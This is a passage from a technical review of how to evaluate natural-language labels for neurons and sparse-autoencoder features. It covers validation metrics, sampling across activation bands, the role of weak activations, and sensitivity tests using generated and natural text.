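|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity alone ("recall") | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Sensitivity alone ("precision") | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
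| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |

Only the last five passed. Correlation here is the Pearson correlation between the two vectors. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without first subtracting each vector's average.

Specificity alone is not enough to validate a label because it uses only the inputs on which the unit fires. Broadening a label to cover more of these inputs can only raise its specificity, and covering more of the other inputs has no effect. This is a serious problem for the common practice of asking people whether a label fits the top-activating examples, because a label as vague as "text" would get a perfect score.

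AUC is poor at detecting extra positive labels because most units fire rarely, and for those units it barely changes. If a unit fires on a share $\gamma$ of inputs and its labels are perfect, adding enough false positives to double the number of positive labels lowers balanced accuracy, which equals AUC for yes-or-no labels, by $\gamma / (2(1-\gamma))$. The drop is about 0.056 for a unit that fires on one input in ten, but only 0.0005 for one that fires on one in 1,000. The same false positives lower F1 by a third and IoU by a half, however rarely the unit fires. Paulo and colleagues report that most sparse-autoencoder features fire on less than 0.1% of their data, so AUC would fall by less than about 0.0005 for most of them.

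Mean activation difference has the opposite weakness. It is the unit's average activation where the concept is present minus its average where the concept is absent. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 on 1,000 of a million inputs and 0 on the rest, and its label marks exactly those 1,000 inputs. If half of the marks are removed at random, the average over the 500 inputs still marked is 1. The other 500 now count among the nearly one million unmarked inputs, whose average rises from 0 to about 0.0005. The score falls only from 1 to about 0.9995, so a label that misses half of the unit's firings still looks almost perfect.

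Tests with newly generated inputs tend to use metrics that don't penalise a label for covering only part of what the unit responds to. These tests count the generated inputs as containing the concept and all others as lacking it, although some of the ordinary inputs contain it too. A metric that ignores missing annotations avoids penalising the label for those errors. Kopf and colleagues' main score for PRISM is of this type, so it doesn't penalise any of a unit's five labels for being too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring sensitivity on generated text and specificity on existing text, then combining the two into F1.

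### What passing does not guarantee

Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient, and cosine similarity shows why. When they added 1 to every activation of a set of neurons in a bird-recognition model, cosine similarity could barely pick out the correct labels, while correlation was unaffected. The next layer can cancel such a constant, so adding one shouldn't change a label's score. The flaw probably matters less for sparse-autoencoder features, whose average activation is close to zero.

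The choice of examples can also make a metric fail a test it otherwise passes. Correlation failed the extra-labels test when computed on a mix of top-activating and random examples, detecting the extra labels for only 60% of units.

The pass marks are averages, and on the output neurons of a model that recognises places, F1 and IoU detected missing labels only 57% of the time. In the two settings with hidden neurons, where nobody knows the true label, the researchers took the concept with the highest IoU as correct. This favours IoU and F1 in those settings, because damaging a label chosen for its high IoU is very likely to lower its IoU. Random damage is a crude model of a bad label, but the five metrics still passed when the researchers replaced it with real subclasses and superclasses of ImageNet's categories.

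A further experiment tested whether each metric scores correct labels higher than incorrect ones. It paired each unit of known function with every candidate label and measured how well the metric separated correct pairs from incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. Correlation had the highest average score, 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84 and F1 at 0.81. Sensitivity alone had failed the missing-labels test but reached 0.80 here, close to F1. AUC reached 0.77 and specificity alone 0.67. Most of these units were output neurons, and Oikarinen and colleagues caution that hidden neurons may behave differently.

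Correlation performed best, which suggests that activation strength carries useful information that F1 and IoU discard. Paulo and colleagues argue that ignoring strength loses little for sparse-autoencoder features, because predicting whether a feature fires could capture most of the variation in its activation. The experiment included no sparse-autoencoder features, so it doesn't test this argument.

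### Measuring correlation at a reasonable cost

Reliable metrics require concept labels for inputs where the feature is silent as well as those where it fires, and collecting these labels is expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) estimates that having three people label a whole image dataset would cost about $600 for one neuron and one label.

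Rater errors add to the problem. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% among online workers. At that rate, a single rater who read the million passages in the worked example would report the concept in about 130,000 passages that lack it and only about 700 that contain it.

To reduce the labelling required, the researchers use importance sampling. An image-recognition model that takes little compute guesses where the concept occurs. The researchers then sample inputs in proportion to how much each is likely to affect the correlation, and weight each one to correct for the uneven sampling. An input that was 1,000 times more likely to be sampled than under uniform sampling counts for a thousandth as much. Top-and-random sampling lacks this correction. Importance sampling reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about one thirtieth of the labels.

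To account for raters' mistakes, they combine the raters' answers using Bayes' rule, starting from a low probability that the concept is present. If that probability is 1%, one "yes" from a rater with a 13% error rate raises it to only about 6%. Combining answers this way reduced the number of ratings needed by roughly another factor of five, and the two methods together cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

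The study covered image models, and applying the method to text would require a similarly efficient way to guess where a concept occurs. Sampling by activation alone worked better than uniform sampling but less well than sampling that also used the guesses. But a sparse feature has an activation of zero on most passages, so sampling by activation alone would be no better than chance at finding which of those passages contain the concept.

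## Sampling across the activation range

A researcher's estimate of a label's specificity depends on which of the unit's firings they read. In the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied, 81% of all firings are on Arabic text, but that share is only 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. A researcher would therefore think the label "Arabic script" almost perfect after reading only the strongest firings, but would probably reject it after reading only the weakest.

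### Dividing the range into bands

The remedy is to sample from the whole range. The researcher runs a corpus through the model, discards every passage on which the unit's activation is zero, and ranks the rest by strength. They cut the ranking into bands, draw the same number of firings at random from each band, and ask a judge whether the labelled concept is present in each. The share of hits in band $b$, written $\hat{p}_b$, estimates the specificity within that band. For an overall figure, the researcher weights each band by the number of firings it contains, $N_b$, out of the total $N$:

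$$\hat{s} = \sum_b \frac{N_b}{N}\, \hat{p}_b$$

The feature from the earlier worked example fires on 1,000 passages, 400 of which contain the labelled concept. Suppose the researcher ranks the passages by their strongest activation, splits them into deciles of 100, and has a judge read them all.

| Decile | Mean activation | Hits per 100 | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | 10 | 100 | 34.5% |
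| 2 | 6 | 90 | 20.7% |
| 3 | 4 | 70 | 13.8% |
| 4 | 3 | 50 | 10.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 30 | 6.9% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 20 | 5.2% |
| 7 | 1 | 15 | 3.4% |
| 8 | 0.7 | 10 | 2.4% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.7% |
| 10 (weakest) | 0.3 | 5 | 1.0% |

Each decile holds a tenth of the firings, so the overall specificity is the unweighted average of the ten deciles' specificities, 0.40. Sampling only the strongest decile would have given 1.00.

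Bricken and colleagues used activation bands of equal width when a person rated their features. Such bands show how a feature's meaning changes with activation strength. But most firings fall into the lowest band, so an unweighted average of the bands' scores doesn't measure the feature's specificity. Suppose there are ten bands, and a label fits 90% of the firings in each of the top nine and 20% of those in the bottom one. The unweighted average is 83%, but if the bottom band holds 90% of all firings, the feature's specificity is only 27%.

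Judges can rarely read every firing, and small samples give imprecise estimates. If a judge finds the concept in 8 of 10 firings sampled from an activation band, the 95% confidence interval for specificity in that band runs from about 0.49 to 0.94. Even with 10 out of 10, the interval extends down to 0.72. With 80 out of 100, it narrows to between 0.71 and 0.87.

The overall estimate is more precise because it pools the bands. In the example, ten firings from each decile would usually put the estimate within about 0.07 of the true 0.40, while 100 firings drawn regardless of strength would put it within about 0.10. Ten per decile is enough to estimate one feature's overall specificity roughly, or to compare averages over hundreds of features, but not to tell whether a particular label starts to fail in the third decile or the fifth.

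Some features fire too rarely to be sampled by decile. A researcher who shows the explainer 40 passages and tests the label on ten new ones from each decile needs at least 140 passages on which the feature fires. Many of the rarer features in Gemma 2 9b would not fire on that many passages in a corpus of ten million tokens.

### Counting firings or weighting them

The figure of 0.40 treats a firing with an activation of 0.3 as equal to one with an activation of 10. If the stronger firing affects the model more, a mistake about it should count for more. Activation-weighted specificity does this by multiplying each band's hits by the band's mean activation $\bar{a}_b$:

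$$\hat{s}_{\text{act}} = \frac{\sum_b N_b\, \bar{a}_b\, \hat{p}_b}{\sum_b N_b\, \bar{a}_b}$$

In the example, this gives 2,088.5 divided by 2,900, or 0.72. The two strongest deciles supply 55% of the total activation, and almost all of their firings are hits. The calculation assumes that hits and misses in the same decile are about equally strong. A researcher who has the individual activations can instead add up the activation on hits and divide by the total.

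The same label on the same feature has a specificity of 0.40 if the researcher counts firings, or 0.72 if the researcher weights them by activation. Both figures are correct, but the first is the chance that a randomly chosen firing fits the label, which is what someone needs to interpret a firing they see. The second estimates how much of the feature's influence the label accounts for, if influence is proportional to activation. That is close to true in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, but it is an assumption in a deeper model. If influence grew with the square of the activation, the same ten bands would give 0.89.

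### Specificity ratings on Claude 3 Sonnet

A judge can answer yes or no for the Arabic feature because Arabic characters are easy to identify. Most concepts have no such test. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues therefore had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each firing matched the label:

| Score | Relation between the label and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |
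| 1 | Related to the passage only vaguely, or not near the marked text |
| 2 | Loosely related to the marked text, or related to what surrounds it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the marked text |

"Scaling Monosemanticity" rated roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, the brain sciences, popular tourist attractions, and transit infrastructure. It plotted how often each score occurred at each activation level, and checked some of the ratings by hand. Strong activations all matched their labels closely, and weaker activations matched less well.

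The researchers chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the result shows that such features exist, not that they are typical. In a separate comparison using the same rubric, randomly chosen features were more specific than neurons in the preceding layer.

A researcher using a graded rubric must also decide which scores count as a match. When the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on another San Francisco landmark, a rater might reasonably score the example 1 or 2. The choice of cutoff then determines whether specificity appears to collapse at weak activations or only decline.

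Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the decline, with different implications for the label. The strength may represent the model's confidence that the concept is present. A weak firing on unrelated text would then be an uncertain guess, and the label can still be right. Or the feature may fire strongly on central examples and weakly on related ideas, so that an accurate label would have to mention both. For instance, the transit feature fired weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Finally, the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only in weak firings, in which case it needs rewriting.

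The remaining explanations are that the autoencoder may not separate features cleanly, or that features in the model may interfere with one another because their directions are not quite at right angles. Bricken and colleagues describe a similar possibility, that the learned direction is at a slight angle to the one they wanted to find. A feature's activation depends on a weighted sum, so if its direction leans slightly towards a second concept, that concept adds a small amount to the sum whenever it appears. The feature would then often fire weakly on the second concept but rarely fire strongly on it.

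Bricken and colleagues provide some evidence for this kind of fault. They trained a second copy of their model from a different random starting point, then trained a new autoencoder on it, and found a matching Arabic feature that was more specific at activations between 0 and 1. The data and the concept were the same, so at least part of the original feature's weak firing on non-Arabic text seems to be an accident of training. Their comparison can't show whether that accident came from training the model or the autoencoder.

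The judge can also make mistakes. Bricken and colleagues tested a DNA feature with an automatic rule that recognised only unbroken strings of A, T, C and G. The rule agreed with the feature at high activations but often disagreed at low ones. They read a sample of the disagreements and found that the feature was indicating DNA in all but two cases, and that the rule had failed because of a space between triplets or a prefix such as "5'-". Unusual examples of a concept may well activate a feature weakly and also be misclassified by the judge, which would make specificity appear to fall faster than it does as activation decreases.

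### Labels written from strong and weak examples

The choice of examples affects how a label is written as well as how it is tested. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing examples for the explainer: only the strongest, a random sample of all passages on which the feature fires, and a stratified sample with equal numbers from each decile. They tested labels for more than 500 features, each on 100 passages where the feature fires, ten from each decile, and 100 where it doesn't. The table gives the median scores. In detection, a scorer judges which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The embedding score measures how similar a label is to each passage.

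| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Stratified | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

These differences are small compared with the variation between features. The middle half of the stratified labels scored between 0.69 and 0.87 on fuzzing. The similarity score reverses the order, perhaps because a short label with a definite topic is easier to match with a passage.

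The results by decile are more informative than the totals. Labels written from the strongest examples were the best at rejecting passages where the feature was silent, but they were less accurate on passages where it fired, especially in the weakest deciles. Every kind of label lost accuracy as activation fell, and these lost it fastest. The totals look similar because a balanced score averages the gain on silent passages with the loss on weak firings. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test on only the strongest examples would have missed this effect.

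Random and stratified examples gave nearly the same results, as expected. Each decile contains a tenth of the firings, so 40 random firings include four from each decile on average, and stratifying only removes chance variation in those counts. Sampling equally from activation intervals of equal width would make a larger difference, because it would show the explainer far more examples with strong activations.

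Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that shows what weak examples can add. The explainer generated a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, from the strongest examples. When given examples from the whole activation range, it generated a label that also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television heroine Buffy. The broader label scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the narrower one. Together, the labels suggest that the feature might respond mainly to the letters "buff", though neither label includes this explanation.

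For another feature, sampling the whole range produced a lower-scoring label. The strongest examples led to a label about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89. Examples from the whole range led to a label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

In the worked example, an explainer given four passages from each decile would see 16 that contain the concept and 24 that don't. It is instructed to describe what the examples have in common. If it tries to cover all 40, it may find only a point of grammar that also occurs in most passages where the feature is inactive. Telling the explainer how strong each activation was could help it discount the weak ones, but when Paulo and colleagues removed this information, the median scores fell by only 0.01. Showing 60 examples instead of 40 didn't help either.

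*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a similar case, a feature that fires inside Python documentation strings in its top seven deciles and in a wide range of other text in the bottom three. The explainer read examples from all the deciles and wrote a label that began "Special characters and symbols used for various purposes". It seems to have left out the most useful detail, the restriction to Python documentation, because its examples included the lower deciles.

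The balanced test penalises the label about prepositions because it applies nearly everywhere, but barely penalises a label that is only moderately too broad. The test therefore probably overrates stratified labels, and their small advantage in the table might shrink or disappear if the passages that don't activate the feature resembled the concept.

A label can also cover the whole activation range by describing each part of it, but automated scorers may handle such labels badly. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared automatic labels with ones written by interpretability researchers. They report that the strongest activations often look clean, while the weaker ones, over 98% of the total, are much noisier. The interpretability researchers tried to account for both. On 27 features, their labels averaged 58% on detection, while labels from the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues averaged 85%.

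For one feature, the automatic label was the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5%. The human label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. The human label applies wherever the automatic one does, and the added phrases are uncommon, so the scorer probably misapplied it. Weak activations don't explain all of the gap, because the human labels also described effects on the model's output, which detection does not test.

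### Predicting the band as a score

The tests so far check only whether a feature fires. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) ask the scorer to predict how strongly it fires. They wanted a detector of AI-written text that uses only features with reliable labels, so they needed a score to decide which features to keep.

The method sorts documents into bins by their highest activation, with an extra bin 0 for documents that don't activate the feature. The explainer reads ten documents, grouped by bin, and writes a label of at most 20 words. A scorer then reads the label and 50 documents, and predicts each document's bin. The score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true bins, which is 1 if the scorer puts the documents in the right order and about 0 if it guesses. The detector keeps a feature if its score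 is about 0.7 or higher.

This uses information that a yes-or-no test discards, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the label predicts strength. Suppose there are $k$ active bins plus the silent one, all with equally many documents, and the scorer's predictions perfectly separate firing from silence but contain no information about how strongly the feature fires. Their correlation with the true bins would be $\sqrt{3/(k+2)}$, which is 0.71 with four active bins and 0.50 with ten. With few bins, a label could therefore pass a threshold of 0.7 without distinguishing weak from strong firing.

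The threshold seems to select better labels. Dugan and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite documents, removing only what one feature's label described, and measured how much each feature's activation changed. In one of their six settings, the targeted features changed by 0.25 on a normalised scale and the others by 0.22, so the labels hardly identified what to remove. Among features that passed the threshold, the changes were 0.63 and 0.27. Applying the threshold widened this gap in all six settings.

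The score tends to miss labels that are too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never occurs elsewhere in the corpus, the label "Tom" gets a perfect score. In an informal check, they had language models turn a sample of labels into exact search patterns and compared the matches with where the features fired. About half the labels matched almost perfectly, and the other half were too broad to varying degrees.

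### Whether weak activations matter

Researchers disagree about how much a poor fit at weak activations should count against a label. Templeton and colleagues are not too concerned, because the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour and they expect very weak ones to mean little. The experiment by Tigges and colleagues on Qwen neurons supports this view, though inneratom-ai's results suggest that some other models depend more on their weaker activations. If weak activations are mostly noise, the 0.72 in the worked example is a fairer score for the label than the 0.40.

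The main argument for also testing labels on weaker firings is that they are so numerous. Only one firing in ten is in its feature's top decile. In Claude 3 Sonnet, up to 300 features are active on an average token, and about 90% of them are therefore firing below their own top decile. Anyone who explains what the model is doing at that token with labels tested only on the top decile is using most of those labels at activation levels where they haven't been tested.

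A weak activation can also have a disproportionately large effect when later parts of the model combine it with others. For example, a later unit might add up its inputs, subtract 2 and set negative results to zero. This unit outputs zero if either a Golden Gate Bridge feature or a positive-sentiment feature activates alone at 1.5, but it outputs 1 if both do, because their sum is 3. A researcher who had discarded both activations as noise could not explain that output. However, a weak activation that never takes a later unit past its threshold has no effect on that unit's output. Only experiments can show which case is more common.

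Quirke and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by eliminating differences in activation strength. They trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders (which predict a layer's output from its input) with every activation forced to be either 0 or 1. On the small model SmolLM2-135M, the average feature became easier to label, but the model's prediction error rose when they substituted the binary version for the original layer. The binary version also had features with no clear meaning that fired very often, in one case on more than half of all tokens. In the ordinary version of the same layer, no feature fired on more than 10% of tokens. Weighted by how often they fired, the binary features were often harder to label than the ordinary ones.

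They hypothesize that training moved the information once held in weak activations into these constantly active features. If so, weak activations carry information the reconstruction needs. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of weak activations, because forcing activations to 0 or 1 also erases the difference between strong and very strong firing. And in a single run on a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary features kept their advantage even after weighting.

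Quirke and colleagues also grouped binary features by how well their labels scored, with about the same number of firings in each group, and removed each group from the model. All the groups had the same effect on prediction error except the two with the highest scores. Firings that are hard to label well evidently still affect the model's predictions.

A weak activation might also have a clear meaning. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that when a neuron responds to several concepts, its activations for each concept form a rough bell curve with a different centre. The paper's method, NeuronLens, therefore assigns each concept a range around its average activation instead of assigning the whole neuron to one concept. A wider range includes more of the concept's activations but also more of its neighbours', so the width is adjustable. On this view, a moderate activation can be a normal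 response to a second concept rather than a weak response to the first.

The most direct evidence comes from image recognition. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time. For each image, they measured a neuron's impact $I$ as the average of its effects on the model's accuracy and on its prediction error. They then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the neuron, and calculated what share of the total impact came from the top fraction $\beta$ of the $n$ images:

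$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta n} |I_{(i)}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |I_{(i)}|}$$

If strength made no difference, the top 10% of images would account for 10% of the impact.

| Images, strongest first | First layer | Last group of layers | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

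Images in the top tenth by activation have about three times the impact of an average image, while those in the bottom half have less than half the average impact. But the top 0.2%, which is 100 images and more than many labelling methods use, accounts for only 1.5% of the neurons' total impact. Activation strength affects impact much more in the later layers than in the first.

A neuron can also respond to different concepts at different activation levels. One neuron in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a label based on its top images would leave out the dogs. Oikarinen and Weng instead label a neuron with several weighted concepts, such as a large weight on "snowmobile" and smaller ones on others, and fit the weights to the neuron's activations on all images.

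These figures probably overstate the role of weak activations in a sparse autoencoder. ResNet-50's neurons are not trained to be inactive on most inputs, so the lower half of the ranking includes a lot of ordinary activity that a sparse feature would not have. The formula also adds up impacts regardless of sign, so small effects that help on one image and harm on another accumulate instead of canceling out. A closer test for sparse features would zero the activations in each decile separately and measure the change in the model's predictions, both for single features and for many features together.

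A researcher who believes that a feature's weak activations are noise can set a threshold and apply the label only above it. In the worked example, a threshold of about 2.5 would keep the top four deciles. Specificity would rise from 0.40 to 0.78, and the feature would keep 79% of its total activation. But the feature would count as inactive in 90 of the 400 passages where it had correctly marked the concept, and sensitivity would fall from 0.50 to 0.39.

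## Testing sensitivity with newly written text

A neuron in GPT-2 XL has the label "days of the week", but it doesn't activate on a sentence that begins "Thursday is usually reserved". The neuron's activating examples can't reveal this error, so the tester has to find or write texts that contain the concept in the label, run them through the model, and count how many activate the neuron.

### Writing sentences from a label

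*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's original work. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, generated 20 words or phrases that fit each label, then wrote a sentence containing each one. A neuron was treated as firing if its activation was above zero on any token of the phrase, so even a weak response counted. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. Most mistakes involved spelling, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters inside its tokens.

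To look for the opposite error, they collected text on which each neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fit the label. They found many errors of both kinds:

| Label | Fires, as predicted | Silent, but the label applies | Fires, but the label doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| days of the week | "every Wednesday evening" | "Thursday is usually reserved" | a sentence about Philadelphia |
| color-related words | "shades of violet and pink" | "shades of magenta" | "opened her own bakery" |
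| the word "most" and words related to comparison | "for most people" | "the most talented artist" | "hostility towards each other" |

Sensitivity averaged 0.64, specificity 0.50, and F1 0.56. Labels about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a sensitivity of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the others. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real labels contained information.

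The correlation between F1 and OpenAI's original score was −0.1, so among these 300 labels, a higher score was no reason to trust a label more. All of them came from the top 0.6%, and correlations within such a narrow range tend to be small, so the original score may still be useful over a wider range. GPT-4 wrote these labels in 2023 for an older model's neurons, so the figures are a poor guide to the quality of current labels.

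### Labels with more than one reading

To write test sentences, the tester has to decide what the label covers, and many labels are ambiguous. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". One of them is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might include all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. The label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" is also ambiguous, because it might or might not cover question marks.

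The choice can change the result greatly. Suppose that this neuron fires only on periods. A tester who takes "specifically periods" as a restriction would write 30 sentences ending in periods and measure a sensitivity of 1. A tester who takes it as an example might write ten sentences each with periods, question marks and exclamation marks, and measure 0.33. Removing ambiguous sentences, as the researchers did, makes the test fairer but hides how vague the label is. They suggest that labels might be better written in a formal notation, such as a programming language. A simpler precaution is to list some cases that the label includes and excludes before looking at any activations.

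### Comparing written inputs with ordinary ones

Counting firings works for units that are usually inactive, but many neurons in image models are somewhat active on most pictures. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer et al., 2024) therefore uses a text-to-image model to generate about 50 pictures of whatever the label describes, and compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on a standard set of control photographs. One score is the AUC, here the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a control photograph does. The other is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

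They checked the method on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. In four image classifiers, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, while random labels averaged 0.44 to 0.49. Generated pictures activated the neurons slightly more than photographs of the same class did, but the distributions overlapped heavily. These neurons represent ordinary objects such as coffee mugs, which image models draw well. The method is less reliable for abstract labels. One labelling method, MILAN, scored below 0.65 on average, and its labels included "white areas" and "nothing". A low score for such a label might mean that the label is wrong, or only that the image model can't draw what it describes.

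*LINE* (2026), a newer method for labelling vision neurons, still uses CoSy as a benchmark. *LINE* also generates images of concepts, which might give it an advantage on a test that relies on generated images.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combined written text with natural text so that they could separate different faults in a label. Of their four scores, one uses steering and the other three concern when the unit fires:

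| Score | Texts | A high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Texts that a language model writes from the label, and random natural texts | The written texts activate the unit more strongly |
| Responsiveness | Natural texts from high and lower activation levels, which a model rates for the concept | Texts with the concept activate the unit more strongly |
| Purity | The same rated texts | Strong activations occur only on the concept |

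Clarity and responsiveness are both $|2\,\text{AUC} - 1|$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Purity is the AUPRC, with the texts ranked by activation.

One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". The label scored high on responsiveness and purity but low on clarity, because a model that writes about belts will mostly describe clothing, which doesn't activate the feature. The natural texts didn't reveal the problem, probably because the researchers chose many of them for their high activations, and those all contained the idiom. The pattern is different when a label names only the main one of a feature's several meanings. Purity is then low because the strong activations include the other meanings.

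Puri and colleagues also compared autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features for the same layer of a Gemma model. With their own labels, average clarity was 0.57 for the smaller autoencoder and 0.46 for the larger one, equivalent to AUCs of about 0.79 and 0.73. They suggest that larger autoencoders divide concepts more finely, which makes it harder for explainers to describe each one exactly. But the larger autoencoder's features might also be less reliable.

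### Writing from examples instead of a label

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* presents a sensitivity test that doesn't use the feature's label. The researchers collected 15 short texts on which a feature fires, ten with the strongest activations and five sampled with a preference for high activations. Each text consisted of the firing token and ten tokens on either side. They marked the tokens where the feature fires, gave the texts to GPT-4.1-mini, and asked it for new texts that kept what the examples had in common and varied only in the ways the examples did. The sensitivity score is the share of ten new texts on which the feature fires. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

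The researchers sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 met the conditions for the test. Most of these scored well. Of the 1,347 that also scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Those 82 are about 6% of the group, though the paper describes them as "many" interpretable features with poor sensitivity.

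To check the new texts, human judges compared 102 texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the 24 real texts that did activate it. They rated all 16 texts written for other features as weakly related or unrelated. So the generated texts usually fit the pattern that a person would see in the examples. That pattern may still not be what activates the feature, because a person and a language model could both overlook the same detail. The sample of 24 activating texts is also too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two groups' ratings.

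Average sensitivity fell as the autoencoders grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with one million. It also fell with size in all seven autoencoder designs the researchers tested, and the decline in the Gemma autoencoders remained after they corrected for how often features fire. Measuring sensitivity didn't require labels, so harder-to-write labels can't fully explain the fall in clarity that Puri and colleagues found.

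These averages leave out many features. The researchers excluded features with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens. They also excluded any that stopped firing on more than 10% of their own examples when those examples were shortened, since such a feature might fail to fire on new text only because it lacks context. The second condition removed 51% of the tested features at the smallest size and 79% at the largest. The decline appeared at every cutoff they tried, but the averages describe only features that need little context.

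### Whether the written text is at fault

A feature may fail to activate on a test text because the text is unnatural, even if the label is correct. Some evidence supports this explanation. About 30% of the texts that GPT-4.1-mini wrote had at most five tokens before the one meant to activate the feature, and these texts were more likely to fail to activate their features. Three of the eight interpretable features with zero sensitivity may have scored zero because the generated texts began with the target phrase. However, most texts with short openings did activate their features, and the generated texts copied long phrases from the examples no more often than the examples repeated one another.

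Natural text avoids the problem. Templeton and colleagues ran the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge through Claude 3 Sonnet in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly on every sentence, and its average activation was the highest of any feature. This is good evidence that the feature doesn't depend on the English words. But a sentence that defines the bridge is about as clear a reference as possible, so the test doesn't measure how often the feature misses a passing mention. Templeton and colleagues call it a basic check. They had more trouble measuring sensitivity rigorously, partly because a feature may represent something more specific than researchers can tell from its examples, and so often fail to fire on text that matches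 the label. They expect this problem to be worse for abstract features.

Two months later, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson of Anthropic tried a larger test on natural text, which they described on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They reasoned that a model can more easily recognise a concept than write about it in all its forms and in the right proportions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens from 0 to 10 for their relevance to each of the four concepts that Templeton and colleagues had examined. Too few snippets were about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The features for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions did not fire on most of the snippets that were highly relevant to their labels. For example, Claude gave a 10 to a passage about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue, but the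 brain science feature did not fire anywhere in it.

So unnatural writing can't be the only cause of low sensitivity. Sensitivity was probably lower here than the averages above 0.85 in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* because the target was broader. In that paper, GPT-4.1-mini imitated a feature's own examples, whereas here Claude accepted anything relevant to the broad topic of transit infrastructure, including a question about tunnel-boring machines.

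Other features often fired where these three did not. For example, one responded near the word "brain" in contexts that the brain science feature missed. The Transformer Circuits Thread note suggests that several features may represent a broad topic together, though it could not account for every clear instance this way. Testing groups of units is also difficult because a random group can score almost as well as one chosen by label. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, training a simple classifier on 16 neurons with similar labels raised F1 to 0.73, but 16 random neurons reached 0.69.

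### Bad labels and features that miss cases

If the missed texts have something in common, the label may have left out a condition. The "days of the week" neuron tended to miss days that did not follow the word "on", and it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". The preposition can't be the whole rule, since the neuron also fired on "every Wednesday evening". A tester could examine the preposition's effect with pairs of sentences that differ only in that word.

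The researchers used such pairs for a neuron with the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". They replaced each adjective with its opposite, changing a minor turning point to a major one, for example. The neuron responded about equally to both versions, so the label was too narrow. The same method can also show that a label is too broad. If a revised label does better, the tester should confirm it on new sentences, because the revision was based on the old ones.

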